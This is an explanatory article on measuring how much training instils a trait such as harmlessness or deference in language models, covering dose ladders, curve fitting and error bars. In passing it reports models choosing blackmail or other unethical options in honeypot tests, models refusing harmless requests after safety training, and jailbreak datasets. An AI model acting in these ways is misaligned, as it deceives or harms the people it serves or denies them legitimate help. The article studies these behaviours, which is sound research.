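# How much training it takes to instil a disposition in a language model, and whether the amounts can be compared

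## What does it mean for a trait to take hold in a language model?

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or part of one. When companies turn these programs into assistants, they train them towards particular traits, such as refusing to help with harm, admitting ignorance or accepting correction. Some researchers measure how much training a trait needs before it shows in what the model writes. They vary the amount of training (the "dose", a term from pharmacology) and record the resulting behaviour (the "response"). The measured amount means little without knowing at which stage of training the dose was given and what the researchers counted as success.

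### From base model to assistant

Training happens in stages, each starting from the weights (the model's adjustable numbers) produced by the previous one. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large amount of text and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. This produces a base model, which will continue any text in any voice. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or write more questions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), an unusually detailed account of an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this stage.

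Midtraining continues the same kind of prediction on more selected text. The term has no standard definition; *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final stages that is shorter than pretraining and typically longer than the final stages. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) used 280 billion and 500 billion on two other models, and describes midtraining as a normal part of building frontier systems. Developers can also use midtraining to work on character, by generating documents that look like ordinary web text but describe how an assistant behaves, or stories in which an AI acts well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an account of safety training at the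 AI company Anthropic, describes several such experiments.

Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate the answers in example conversations, and it begins to behave as an assistant. The largest Olmo 3 model that reasons in writing before it answers went through about 2.25 million examples twice. It then had preference tuning on 200,000 pairs, each made up of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a checking program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Olmo 3 had about 105,000 prompts for this stage.

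Post-training uses far less data than the stages before it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, a small open model, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining, 3.2 trillion in midtraining and 37.5 billion in post-training. Post-training therefore made up about a third of one per cent of the total, and only part of it concerned character.

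### Dispositions, skills and recited facts

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Philosophers usually describe dispositions by a stimulus and a characteristic manifestation. Salt, for example, is soluble because it dissolves when someone puts it in water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that few cases are this clear, since it is uncertain whether splintering counts as a manifestation of fragility. On the simple analysis, a thing has a disposition if it would give the response on meeting the stimulus. Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* argues that this analysis is false, because the stimulus itself can remove or create the disposition, and credits the refutation to C. B. Martin. A similar problem arises in testing language models, because a prompt that looks like a test may draw out behaviour that ordinary prompts do not.

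Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, defines a disposition in a language model as a stable behavioural tendency that appears across diverse tasks and is independent of accuracy on any of them. Its independence from accuracy separates it from a skill. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do.

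The difference has a mathematical form. In the usual model of a skill, the probability of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that tendencies do not work like this, and they multiply two such curves:

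P = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, L and U are the lower and upper limits that the task tolerates, and A scales the peak to 1. The resulting curve is shaped like a hill. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a one per cent chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), but neither a reckless system nor a timid one will choose it.

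A model can also be too reluctant or too ready to accept correction. The first kind keeps defending its mistakes, and the second abandons a right answer whenever somebody objects. A test that only counts concessions would give the second kind a perfect score.

A model can also learn to sound as if it has a disposition without gaining the skill behind it. Sadasivan trained a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) on 1,085 examples meant to instil habits such as checking its work and admitting doubt. An early evaluation showed a gain of 33.9 points on a scale of appropriate uncertainty, but the gain disappeared once the judge scored the trained and untrained models under identical conditions. The trained model did write phrases like "let me reconsider", but when it was told that its first answer was wrong, it recovered in only 7.5% of cases, compared with 10.5% for the untrained model. No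 model in the study had more than about 2.3 billion parameters, and larger ones may well do better.

Reciting a rule is different from following it. Anthropic has a constitution that sets out the character and values it wants its assistant, Claude, to have. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about this constitution, then tested them on factual recall of it, on open-ended questions about values, and on a fictional scenario in which the model could resort to blackmail. Across their experimental models, recall scores correlated closely with scores on the other two tests, so the documents had taught the models more than text to repeat. However, later reinforcement learning improved recall without improving the open-ended scores, and the models still gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think".

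### Four senses of taking hold

Suppose a company trains a model to accept correction. In every training example, a user points out a mistake in a calculation, and the assistant checks the calculation, admits the mistake and fixes it. Every example also begins with a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't normally see) telling the assistant to welcome correction. The company decides that the trait has taken hold once 90 of 100 test answers show it.

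| Sense of "taking hold" | Test | Examples needed (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| On prompts like the training ones | A user points out a slip in a new calculation | 300 |
| On unlike prompts | A supervisor stops the model halfway through moving a database | 4,000 |
| Without a system prompt | A new calculation, with the standing instruction removed | 1,500 |
| After further training | A new calculation, after weeks of training to finish coding jobs | 6,000 |

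The table gives four figures for how much training it takes to instil one trait in one model, and the largest is twenty times the smallest. The rows also don't have a fixed order. If the company had left the system prompt out of half its examples, the 1,500 might have fallen close to 300 while the other figures stayed the same.

Real experiments show the same gaps. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in "honeypots", fictional scenarios that offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal. They fine-tuned on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar scenarios in which the assistant refused the unethical option, and the rate of misconduct fell from 22% to 15%. When the answers also included ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%. This counts as success in the first sense of taking hold. But training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misconduct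 in a separate automated audit, which covered other kinds of situation. The team came to regard the method as risky because it makes the test unreliable without fixing the underlying problem. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, draws on virtue ethics to argue similarly that an evaluator's approval of a model's outputs is not enough, and that one also needs evidence that the disposition persists when conditions and incentives change.

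The effect of the system prompt should be tested separately because it can be large. *EigenBench* (2025) combined five commercial models with five opening instructions, one neutral and the others asking for a persona such as a utilitarian or a Taoist. The instruction explained 79% of the variance in scores for value alignment, and the model explained 21%. Those proportions depend on how different the chosen personas are. Still, a test that keeps a system prompt encouraging the trait may measure the effect of the prompt more than that of the training.

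Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring depth directly in *Open Character Training*. They trained 11 personas, including a sarcastic one and a loving one, into three small open models, then told the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally. Personas that existed only in a system prompt often collapsed into a generic helpful assistant, while the trained ones held up better on average. In a second test, the original, untrained model wrote the first reply and the trained model had to continue from it. A classifier's accuracy at identifying the persona was then scored from 0 to 1. For a Llama model, the score was 0.79 after the first stage of character training and 0.95 after a further 12,000 transcripts in which the model described itself or talked to itself. The extra data differed in kind as well as amount, so the rise doesn't show how much training is needed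 for a given depth, but the first stage alone would have looked adequate on an easier test.

As for the fourth sense, Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from their constitutional documents persisted through a later run of reinforcement learning.

### Units of dose

The dose is the amount of training aimed at a trait. Researchers count it in examples, tokens, reinforcement-learning steps or as a share of a dataset. The response is usually the percentage of test answers that show the trait. Sample efficiency is how small a dose is needed to reach a given level of response. Two traits differ in sample efficiency if one reaches, for example, 90% with fewer examples than the other, after allowing for the error bars on both.

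These units don't convert simply into one another. A thousand examples, each with a short question and a one-line reply, come to perhaps 100,000 tokens. The honeypot transcripts at Anthropic averaged about 3,000 tokens each, so a thousand of them come to about 3 million. Training may pass over the same examples once or four times, and some papers report only the distinct material while others report everything the model processed. The number of examples can also be much larger than the number of distinct problems. The largest mathematics portion of the Olmo 3 fine-tuning data has about 753,000 examples, but most problems recur about 16 times with different solutions, which leaves roughly 47,000 distinct problems.

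Shares of a dataset can also mislead when the datasets differ in size. By Ettinger and colleagues' published counts, safety examples rose from 3.8% of the fine-tuning data to 5.9% of the preference pairs, but their number fell from about 86,000 to about 12,000.

Reinforcement learning is even harder to count, because the model produces the text it trains on. Each step updates the weights once, using a batch of scored answers. The Olmo team first stopped at 750 steps and later continued to 2,300 with the same prompts, and the model's score on safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The prompts covered instruction-following, mathematics, coding and general chat. There was no safety category, so a strict count of examples aimed at safety would be zero, though some of the chat may have touched on harmful requests.

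"Dose" has an unrelated meaning in work on activation steering, a technique that alters a model's internal signals while it is answering and leaves its weights unchanged. There it means the strength of the intervention. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, note that the same setting produces different amounts of a trait in different models and for different traits. To get a score of 60 out of 100 from one model, they needed a strength of 1.22 for "evil", 0.87 for sycophancy and 0.61 for making things up. These figures don't indicate how much training any of the three traits would take.

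### Why anyone wants to compare two traits

Much of the interest in these measurements comes from having to choose which traits to train into a model. One candidate is deference, a tendency to leave final decisions to the people responsible for the model, including decisions to correct it or switch it off. Another is good values of the model's own, so that it acts well on its own judgement. If deference took hold after far less training, that would count in its favour, because developers could instil it with a dataset small enough to write and check by hand, and would have less reason to worry that they had stopped training too early. This would not settle the choice, since a trait that takes little training to instil may still be the wrong one.

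Existing training data seldom separates deference from good values. The instruction that worked best in the honeypot experiments was to oppose deception, follow established rules, speak up against unjust ones and ultimately let humans decide. It combined deference with good values, so its success cannot be credited to either alone.

A fair comparison would need separate data for each target. Even then, the two traits would show up in response to different prompts, since deference shows when somebody corrects or overrules the model, whereas good values bear on almost any request. It is also easier to specify what accepting a correction requires than what acting well requires.

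## How is a dose-response experiment set up, and how is its curve read?

In a dose-response experiment, researchers train several copies of one model on different amounts of material meant to instil a trait, then give every copy the same test. The method comes from toxicology and drug testing, which have established rules for spacing doses and for deciding when two curves are comparable. To compare deference with good values, researchers would need one such experiment for each, and flaws in either experiment would affect the comparison.

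### Building a ladder of doses

An experiment on the trait of accepting correction could use doses of 0, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 training examples. Each dose above 30 is about three times the one before it, because 30 extra examples matter a great deal at low doses and hardly at all at high ones. Bioassays (tests of how strongly a substance acts on living material) use the same kind of spacing. *Estimating Potency in High-Throughput Screening Experiments*, for instance, simulates fifteen concentrations evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, from 0.0001 to 100 micromolar.

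Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider (2014), in *Optimal experimental designs for dose–response studies with continuous endpoints*, calculated which doses estimate a curve most precisely for a given number of measurements. For the most common S-shaped curve, they recommend four doses with equal numbers of measurements: the lowest available, the highest, and one at each end of the steep part. On a curve of standard steepness, the middle two are about 0.37 and 2.7 times the half-effect dose, the dose that produces half of the total change. If the half-effect dose were 100 examples, the middle two would be 37 and 272 examples. Spreading the measurements evenly across the whole range on a logarithmic scale takes 128 measurements to match the precision of 100 at the recommended doses.

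But these positions depend on the half-effect dose, which the experiment is supposed to find. Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider cite an argument from toxicology for using more dose groups, even with fewer animals in each, to reduce the risk of misplacing the doses. The same reasoning supports using six or more rungs for a trait that nobody has measured before, although each extra rung requires another training run.

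Each larger set should contain the smaller ones. If the researchers drew the 300 examples afresh, that set might happen to be weaker than the set of 100, and the curve would dip for a reason unrelated to dose. But if the first 30 examples are unusually good, nesting raises the results for every larger set too, so the researchers should repeat the series at least once from a different draw.

Training length also has to stay the same. If a model goes through its examples twice, in batches of 32, with one weight update per batch, it gets about two updates from 30 examples and about 188 from 3,000. A curve drawn from these models would mix the effect of the examples with the effect of training for longer. To avoid this, the experimenter adds neutral examples of similar length, such as recipes or grammar questions, until every set has the same total. With a total of 6,000, for example, every model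 gets 375 updates.

The zero dose is a copy of the model trained on 6,000 neutral examples, rather than the original model, because fine-tuning on harmless material can itself change behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on medical advice and varied the share of it that was harmful. After one Llama model was trained only on correct advice, its refusal rate for harmful requests was 19 percentage points lower than before fine-tuning. That comparison was unplanned, but a researcher who measured every dose against the original model would have wrongly attributed such a drop to the harmful advice.

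The result also depends on the random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples. Two runs on the same data with different seeds produce somewhat different models. Testing six doses with three seeds each takes 18 training runs for one trait, so researchers often do fewer. Kaplan trained one model for most doses and repeated only a few. If the error bars reflect only the choice of test questions, they describe one trained model, and another model trained the same way could score outside them.

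The test prompts must be new to the model and should preferably come from a different source from the training prompts. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, took their training questions from a collection that hired workers had written to provoke harmful answers. They tested on other material, including 100 malicious instructions generated by a language model and a set based on hate speech that experts had annotated. They also included 50 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Without such prompts, a model that refuses everything would look like the best result.

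If researchers test seven traits in a pilot and pursue the one that moved most, part of that movement was probably luck, and reusing the same questions will overstate the effect. Kaplan chose two traits after a pilot and wrote new questions for both.

### Adding, replacing or reading checkpoints

In the ladder above, trait examples replace neutral ones in a set of fixed size. Other researchers add trait examples to a fixed base, or train a single model and test it at intervals. The three designs can give different curves for the same trait.

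| Design | What the researchers vary | What changes along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding examples to a fixed base | Number of trait examples | Total data and number of training steps |
| Replacing part of a fixed set | Share of trait examples | Number of neutral examples, which falls |
| Reading checkpoints of one run | Training completed so far | Learning rate and position in the data; all points share one seed |

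Bianchi and colleagues used the adding design. They started with 20,000 general instructions and added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. The models went through the data four times in batches of 128, so the largest dose added about 60 steps to a run of roughly 600. That difference of about a tenth is probably too small to explain a large change in behaviour. Without the general instructions, the largest dose would have taken twenty times as many steps as the smallest. The team also kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation error for each model, so models given different doses may have stopped at different points in training. The adding design resembles what a developer would do in practice, because developers wouldn't throw away useful data to make room for safety examples.

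Kaplan's replacing design used the same 6,000 medical questions at every dose. At higher doses, more of the questions had harmful answers, and each larger dose included all the harmful answers from the smaller ones. Any difference between doses therefore had to come from the answers or from chance in training and testing. But each harmful answer replaced a good one, so a fall in good conduct could come partly from the loss of good answers, and at 100% none were left. The curve was also measured at only one dataset size. A 10% dose was 600 harmful examples among 6,000, and the curve cannot show what 600 would do among 60,000.

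Matching the questions is harder when the disposition is deference. An assistant told to stop will either stop or carry on, so the control set has no neutral answer to use. The researchers would have to use unrelated prompts as filler, so both the prompts and the answers would change with the dose.

Measuring checkpoints from a single run takes much less compute, since that run supplies the whole curve. The result is a training trajectory, like the two safety scores that the Olmo team obtained after 750 and 2,300 reinforcement-learning steps. Its points are not independent, because each checkpoint inherits the weights of the one before. A lucky seed can raise the scores at every checkpoint, so ten checkpoints can seem to confirm a result that is due to chance.

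A trajectory is also a poor guide to how a short, complete run would turn out, because of the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets the size of each weight update, and developers usually lower it during a run, often to nearly zero. A checkpoint at step 500 of a 2,000-step run comes from a period of large updates, whereas a run planned for 500 steps would have ended with small ones. The two models may behave differently even though they have processed the same amount of data.

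Repeating the run with other seeds helps with the first of these problems. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) plots a thin line for each seed and a bold one for the mean, so readers can see whether one run is skewing the mean. It also varied the number of distinct sentences in the training set but showed the model 1,200 sentences in every epoch. This separates the variety of examples from the total amount of training, which none of the three designs does by itself.

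### The log-logistic curve

Once the researchers have a percentage for each dose, they can draw a smooth curve through the points. Ritz, Baty and colleagues (2015), in *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, describe the log-logistic family as by far the most used. Its four-parameter form, which pharmacologists also know as the Hill equation, is

R(d) = R0 + (Rmax − R0) / (1 + (D50/d)^h).

R(d) is the response at dose d. R0 is the response at dose zero, which for a trait is the percentage of the control model's test answers that already show the trait. Rmax is the plateau that the curve approaches as the dose grows. D50 is the half-effect dose, at which the denominator is 2 and the response is halfway between R0 and Rmax. The exponent h sets the curve's steepness. Going from 10% to 90% of the total change requires multiplying the dose by 81 when h = 1 and by 9 when h = 2.

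Six doses are few for estimating four quantities. If the largest dose still lies on the steep part of the curve, the data contain no plateau, and many combinations of Rmax and D50 fit about equally well. A half-effect dose estimated from such an experiment is largely an extrapolation.

The formula also cannot describe an effect that reverses with more training. In toxicology, the effects of some substances change direction as the dose rises, and Ritz and colleagues list separate equations for them. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found three dose-response shapes among five traits. Autonomy and deference strengthened with the dose until the output suddenly collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at middle doses and then settled into a different pattern. For persistence and risk calibration, a higher dose only suppressed the model's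 usual behaviour. The dose there was the strength of activation steering, so the shapes may not carry over to training, but they are still a reason to plot the raw points before trusting a fitted curve.

### Why the ranking depends on the level

Researchers often read the curve backwards, starting from a target level and asking what dose reaches it. Solving the equation for d gives

d = D50 · ((R − R0) / (Rmax − R))^(1/h).

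In an invented example, two traits both have h = 1 and level off at 90%. Trait A starts at 10% and has a half-effect dose of 100 examples, while trait B starts at 40% and has a half-effect dose of 200. To reach 60%, A needs 100 × 50/30 ≈ 167 examples and B needs 200 × 20/30 ≈ 133. To reach 80%, A needs 100 × 70/10 = 700 and B needs 200 × 40/10 = 800.

| Target level | Examples for A | Examples for B | B's dose divided by A's |
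|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 167 | 133 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 300 | 300 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 700 | 800 | 1.14 |
| 85% | 1,500 | 1,800 | 1.20 |

B needs less training than A to reach a pass mark below 70%, and more to reach one above it. A team that chose 60% would report that B is easier to instil, and a team that chose 80% would report the opposite from the same models.

B's half-effect dose is twice A's, but B never needs more than 1.25 times A's dose to reach the same level. The half-effect doses differ more because they mark different levels, since A is at 50% when it is halfway up its own curve and B is at 65%. Ritz and colleagues distinguish relative doses, defined by a fraction of the curve's own range, from absolute doses, defined by a fixed response. They consider absolute doses usually more relevant for yes-or-no outcomes, which most trait tests count.

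Bioassay researchers met this problem when they tried to express one substance's strength as a multiple of another's. They call the ratio of the doses that produce the same effect the relative potency. It is a single number only if the curves are parallel, meaning that they share the same R0, Rmax and h and differ only by a sideways shift on a logarithmic dose axis. Everything except D50 then cancels in the equation for d, so the ratio is the same at every response level. Ritz, Cedergreen and colleagues (2006) showed in *Relative potency in nonsimilar dose–response curves* that no single effective dose is enough to compare herbicides when the curves' upper or lower limits differ substantially. They recommend treating relative potency as a function of the response level. Wrongly assuming that the curves are parallel can greatly distort the ratio at the 90% level, which matters for killing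 weeds, and at the 10% level, which matters for sparing the crop.

Regulated laboratories check that curves are parallel before they calculate a ratio. *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab*, on an antibody drug, required each pair of curves to be equivalent in steepness, upper limit and the distance between the upper and lower limits. *Development of an In Vitro Test Method*, on a vaccine component, provisionally required the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the slopes to lie between 0.67 and 1.50, and the interval for the ratio of the upper limits to lie between 0.50 and 2.00.

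Traits A and B would pass the vaccine check, because their slopes and upper limits are identical. They would fail the bevacizumab check, because A rises by 80 points and B by 50. Two samples in the same assay normally start at the same level, since a zero dose of either is the same thing. But two traits have different tests, so a model may score differently on them before training.

One response is to measure each trait as a fraction of its own range. On that scale, B needs exactly twice A's dose at every point. Dinse and Umbach, in *Relative Potency Functions for Dose-Response Studies*, point out that when the limits differ, this is a different definition of potency. Which definition is better depends partly on whether the limits differ because of the substances themselves or only because of where the data came from. For traits, it depends on whether B starts at 40% because the model already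 has much of the trait or because the test is easy. A developer who needs a model to behave well in 80% of cases will care about the absolute level either way, but the rescaled curve may be more useful to someone studying how quickly models learn. A published comparison should include the whole curves, or at least the doses at several levels.

### How small a change the test can detect

At 700 examples, trait A has reached 80% and trait B 78.9%. The ranking at 80% therefore depends on a difference of about one percentage point, which many tests cannot detect.

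In a null test, researchers question the same model twice to see how much its scores differ through noise alone. Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of model and settings, on a test of whether a model seeks more resources or power than its task needs. The two scores typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. A null test doesn't measure variation between training runs, which requires extra seeds, or between servers. Kaplan found that the same model's scores varied by up to about 3 points from one server to another, so all the rungs of a ladder should be tested on the same server.

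Paraphrased prompts often make a result look more precise than it is. Kaplan's test had 30 questions in six wordings each, or 180 prompts, but a model that answers one wording badly will tend to answer the others badly too. If answers to different wordings of a question have correlation ρ and each question has m wordings, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent prompts. With six wordings and a correlation of 0.4, that factor is 3, so the average of the 180 answers is only as precise as the average of 60 independent ones. Kaplan measured factors of up to about 3.

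The standard remedy is to treat the question as the unit of analysis. The researchers draw 30 questions at random from the 30, allowing repeats and keeping all six wordings of each question together, then recalculate the difference between the two models. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) supplies formulas for the same purpose, including versions for two models that answer the same questions. Pairing the models' answers to each question removes the variation caused by differences in question difficulty. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that with very few questions, even these corrections give standard errors that are too small.

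Researchers use the standard error to calculate the minimum detectable change, which is the smallest true change they would usually detect. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, they report a change only when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true change were exactly that size, they would miss it half the time. For them to detect it 80% of the time (80% power), the true change has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. A standard error of 2 points therefore gives a minimum detectable change of 5.6 points.

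The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, so halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions. Adding paraphrases of existing questions helps much less. In the example with a correlation of 0.4, even unlimited paraphrases of the same 30 questions would reduce the standard error by only about a tenth.

A small error in the measured response can produce a large error in the estimated dose. If trait A's true level at 700 examples could be anywhere from 77% to 83%, the corresponding doses on its curve range from 515 to 1,043 examples. The error in the dose grows as the curve flattens, so a target just below the plateau is the least reliable one for comparing two traits.

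A finding of no change needs the same care. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of stored memories in language-model systems, found a difference of 0.009 on its main measure, but the smallest difference it could have detected was about 0.033. Detecting an effect of the observed size would have taken an estimated ten to fifteen times the sample, and the paper treats the result as compatible with both a small effect and none. Kaplan reports such results as bounds. If the 90% interval for a difference runs from −1 to +4 points, the bound is ±4, and a reader can decide whether 4 points would matter.

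### Thresholds, and traits that never arrive

Some published curves stay flat for several doses and then jump. The model may have changed abruptly, but a pass mark can produce the same shape even when the change is gradual. For example, graders might score each answer from 0 to 100, and the average might rise from 40 to 50, 60, 70 and 80 as the dose doubles four times. Individual answers scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 5. If the researchers count an answer as showing the trait only when it scores at least 65, the percentages of answers that count are 0, 0, 16, 84 and 100. About two thirds of the apparent change falls between the third and fourth doses, although the average score rose by the same amount at every step.

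The choice of categories matters in the same way. In Kaplan's test of whether a model accepts being stopped or modified, only full acceptance counted as a good answer, so a model that moved from flat refusal to conditional acceptance would have shown no change. Kaplan therefore also had a second model grade the answers from 1 to 7. Finer grades help less when most answers are already at the top of the scale, as in one control model, where 97% scored 7. Measures based on the probability a model gives to an answer need no pass mark.

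Another kind of threshold is the lowest dose at which the result differs significantly from the control. Toxicologists use a similar quantity, the highest dose at which they observe no harm, which depends on the size of the study as well as on the substance. With four times as many questions, the same models would show a significant difference at a lower dose. Testing many doses also makes false positives more likely. When nothing has changed, ten independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for this across all the comparisons, including any that a researcher might leave out of the write-up.

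Finally, a trait may not reach the target by the end of the ladder. If the target is 80% and the model is still at 74% after 3,000 examples, the largest number tested, the correct entry is "more than 3,000", which statisticians call a censored result. Writing 3,000 would understate the difficulty, and leaving the trait out would hide it. If the curve has clearly levelled off at 74%, the report should also include this, because more examples of the same kind would probably not help. Conversely, a trait that already stands at 85% in the control model needs no examples to reach 80%, and its result reflects earlier training.

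Censoring also affects averages over seeds. If three runs reach the target at 600, 700 and 900 examples and two never reach it, the average of the successful runs is 733, which leaves out the two failures. The median of all five is 900, however many more examples the other two would have needed. If most runs fail, the median is known only to be more than 3,000.

A comparison may then be possible only at a lower level. *Contribution of Priority PAHs and POPs to Ah Receptor-Mediated Activities*, a study of polluted river sediment, used the 25% level instead of the half-effect dose because most of its samples produced less than 25% of the maximum effect of dioxin, its reference substance. Similarly, if one of two traits stalls at 50%, the two can be compared at 40%, but a developer could not use the result to judge which is easier to bring to 90%.

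## How many examples have harmlessness, honesty and deference taken?

The number of examples needed is easier to measure for harmlessness than for honesty or deference, because graders can usually recognise a refusal and researchers already have large collections of harmful requests for training and testing. They have greatly reduced harmful answers with anywhere from ten to several thousand examples. There is often a limit to how many examples are useful, because beyond it the model starts to refuse harmless requests as well.

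### Eighty texts in 2021

Solaiman and Dennison (2021) reported an early result from OpenAI in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, none of them trained as assistants, on 80 questions and answers. They wrote down the positions they wanted the models to take on eight sensitive subjects, including terrorism, health and relationships, and hired a professional writer to produce matching answers. Only ten of the questions dealt with subjects on which the model had done badly, and the other 70 covered broad topics such as history and government policy.

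Human raters scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted the chosen positions. The trained models scored higher on every subject, and the gain grew with model size. The researchers also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. The controls scored between the original and the trained models on an automatic measure of toxicity, so part of the drop in toxicity probably came from training on good prose of any kind.

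The same 80 texts affected answers on some topics more than others. The average rating rose from 3.04 to 4.23 for answers about relationships, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 for answers about terrorism. Each average covered 15 answers per model, so some of this difference may be noise. Even so, the same training texts can change one value much more than another, and a single average across topics would hide that difference.

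Solaiman and Dennison chose the size of the dataset after small experiments on the largest model, in which punctuation, answer length and success at answering the question had mostly settled by about 60 examples. These are measures of form, and they don't show how many examples the values themselves needed. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), suggests that people will need relatively fewer examples for larger models. The study didn't test this, because it varied the size of the model but used 80 examples each time.

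### From 100 to 2,000 safety examples

Bianchi and colleagues added six different amounts of safety examples, from 100 to 2,000, to 20,000 general instructions. They trained a separate model on each mix, which let them plot how the results changed with the number of safety examples. Results were similar for LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and Falcon with 7 billion.

Without any safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. They graded the whole series of models with a scoring model trained on human ratings of harm from 0 to 4. Harm began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 examples, or 2.4% to 4.8% of the combined data, reduced it substantially. General ability hardly changed, as the model scored 77.2% on a standard set of yes-or-no questions with no safety examples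 and 77.1% with 2,000.

As the number of safety examples grew, the model wrongly treated more safe prompts as dangerous. The 50 test prompts were safe but resembled unsafe ones (how to kill weeds, for example), and came from an early version of a test called XSTest, ten of each of five kinds. At 2,000 safety examples, the model treated more than half of these prompts as dangerous. With 50 prompts, an estimate near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 14 points either way, and a wider one if prompts of the same kind tend to fail together. The test is therefore precise enough to show a serious problem at 2,000 examples, but not to show at what number the problem began.

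The second curve, which tracks refusals of harmless requests, limits how many examples are useful. Suppose (the figures are invented) that after 1,000 examples a model answers 10% of harmful requests and refuses 25% of the harmless ones that look harmful. After 2,000 examples, it answers 8% and refuses 50%. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful and 300 are harmless lookalikes, the second thousand examples prevent 2 harmful answers and cause 75 wrongful refusals. A developer worried about help with biological weapons might accept that trade-off, but somebody running a gardening service would not. The best number of examples therefore depends on the two curves, which requests the model will receive, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

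The wording of the prompts also affected the result. The safety examples were originally questions, such as how to break into a house, and the researchers rewrote them as instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking into one. Models trained on the original questions complied with unsafe instructions more often than models trained on the rewritten versions, a difference that counting examples doesn't capture.

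The wording of the test mattered even more. Even with no safety training, the model usually disagreed with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but it wrote an argument for the same claim when told to. If the test had contained only opinion questions, the model would have seemed to need no safety examples.

### Why the upper limit moves

Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their models refused too much partly because the training data contained too few harmless requests that look harmful. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. They built a set of 1,200 harmful requests with safe answers and 1,200 harmless requests that tend to provoke refusals, with helpful answers. They compared it with sets of the same size containing only one kind of request, and with two much larger public collections, TRIDENT-Edge and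 WildJailbreak. TRIDENT-Edge consists of harmful requests, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). WildJailbreak contains harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful.

The table gives the results for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training. Each percentage is an average over several tests.

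| Training data | Examples | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Harmless lookalikes only | 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half of each | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random part | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.0% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, whole | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| WildJailbreak, random part | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% |
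| WildJailbreak, whole | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |

With TRIDENT-Edge, eight times as many examples made almost no difference, so the smaller number was probably already near the point where adding more stops helping. With WildJailbreak, about a hundred times as many examples improved both measures but still left more unsafe answers than 2,400 examples from TRIDENT-Edge, from the harmful requests alone or from the mixed set. Training on the mixed set halved the rate of wrongful refusal compared with training on harmful requests alone, but raised the rate of unsafe answers by about two percentage points. Some of that increase may have come from the mixed set having only half as many harmful requests.

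Bianchi and colleagues' upper limit therefore applies to their kind of data. A developer who adds lookalikes can probably use more safety examples before refusals become a problem. But the advantage depends on the test. On XSTest, the model trained on all of WildJailbreak refused 6.4% of harmless prompts, and the one trained on the mixed set refused 34.8%. The mixed set did better on two of the five tests and worse on three, and its average was lower by less than a point.

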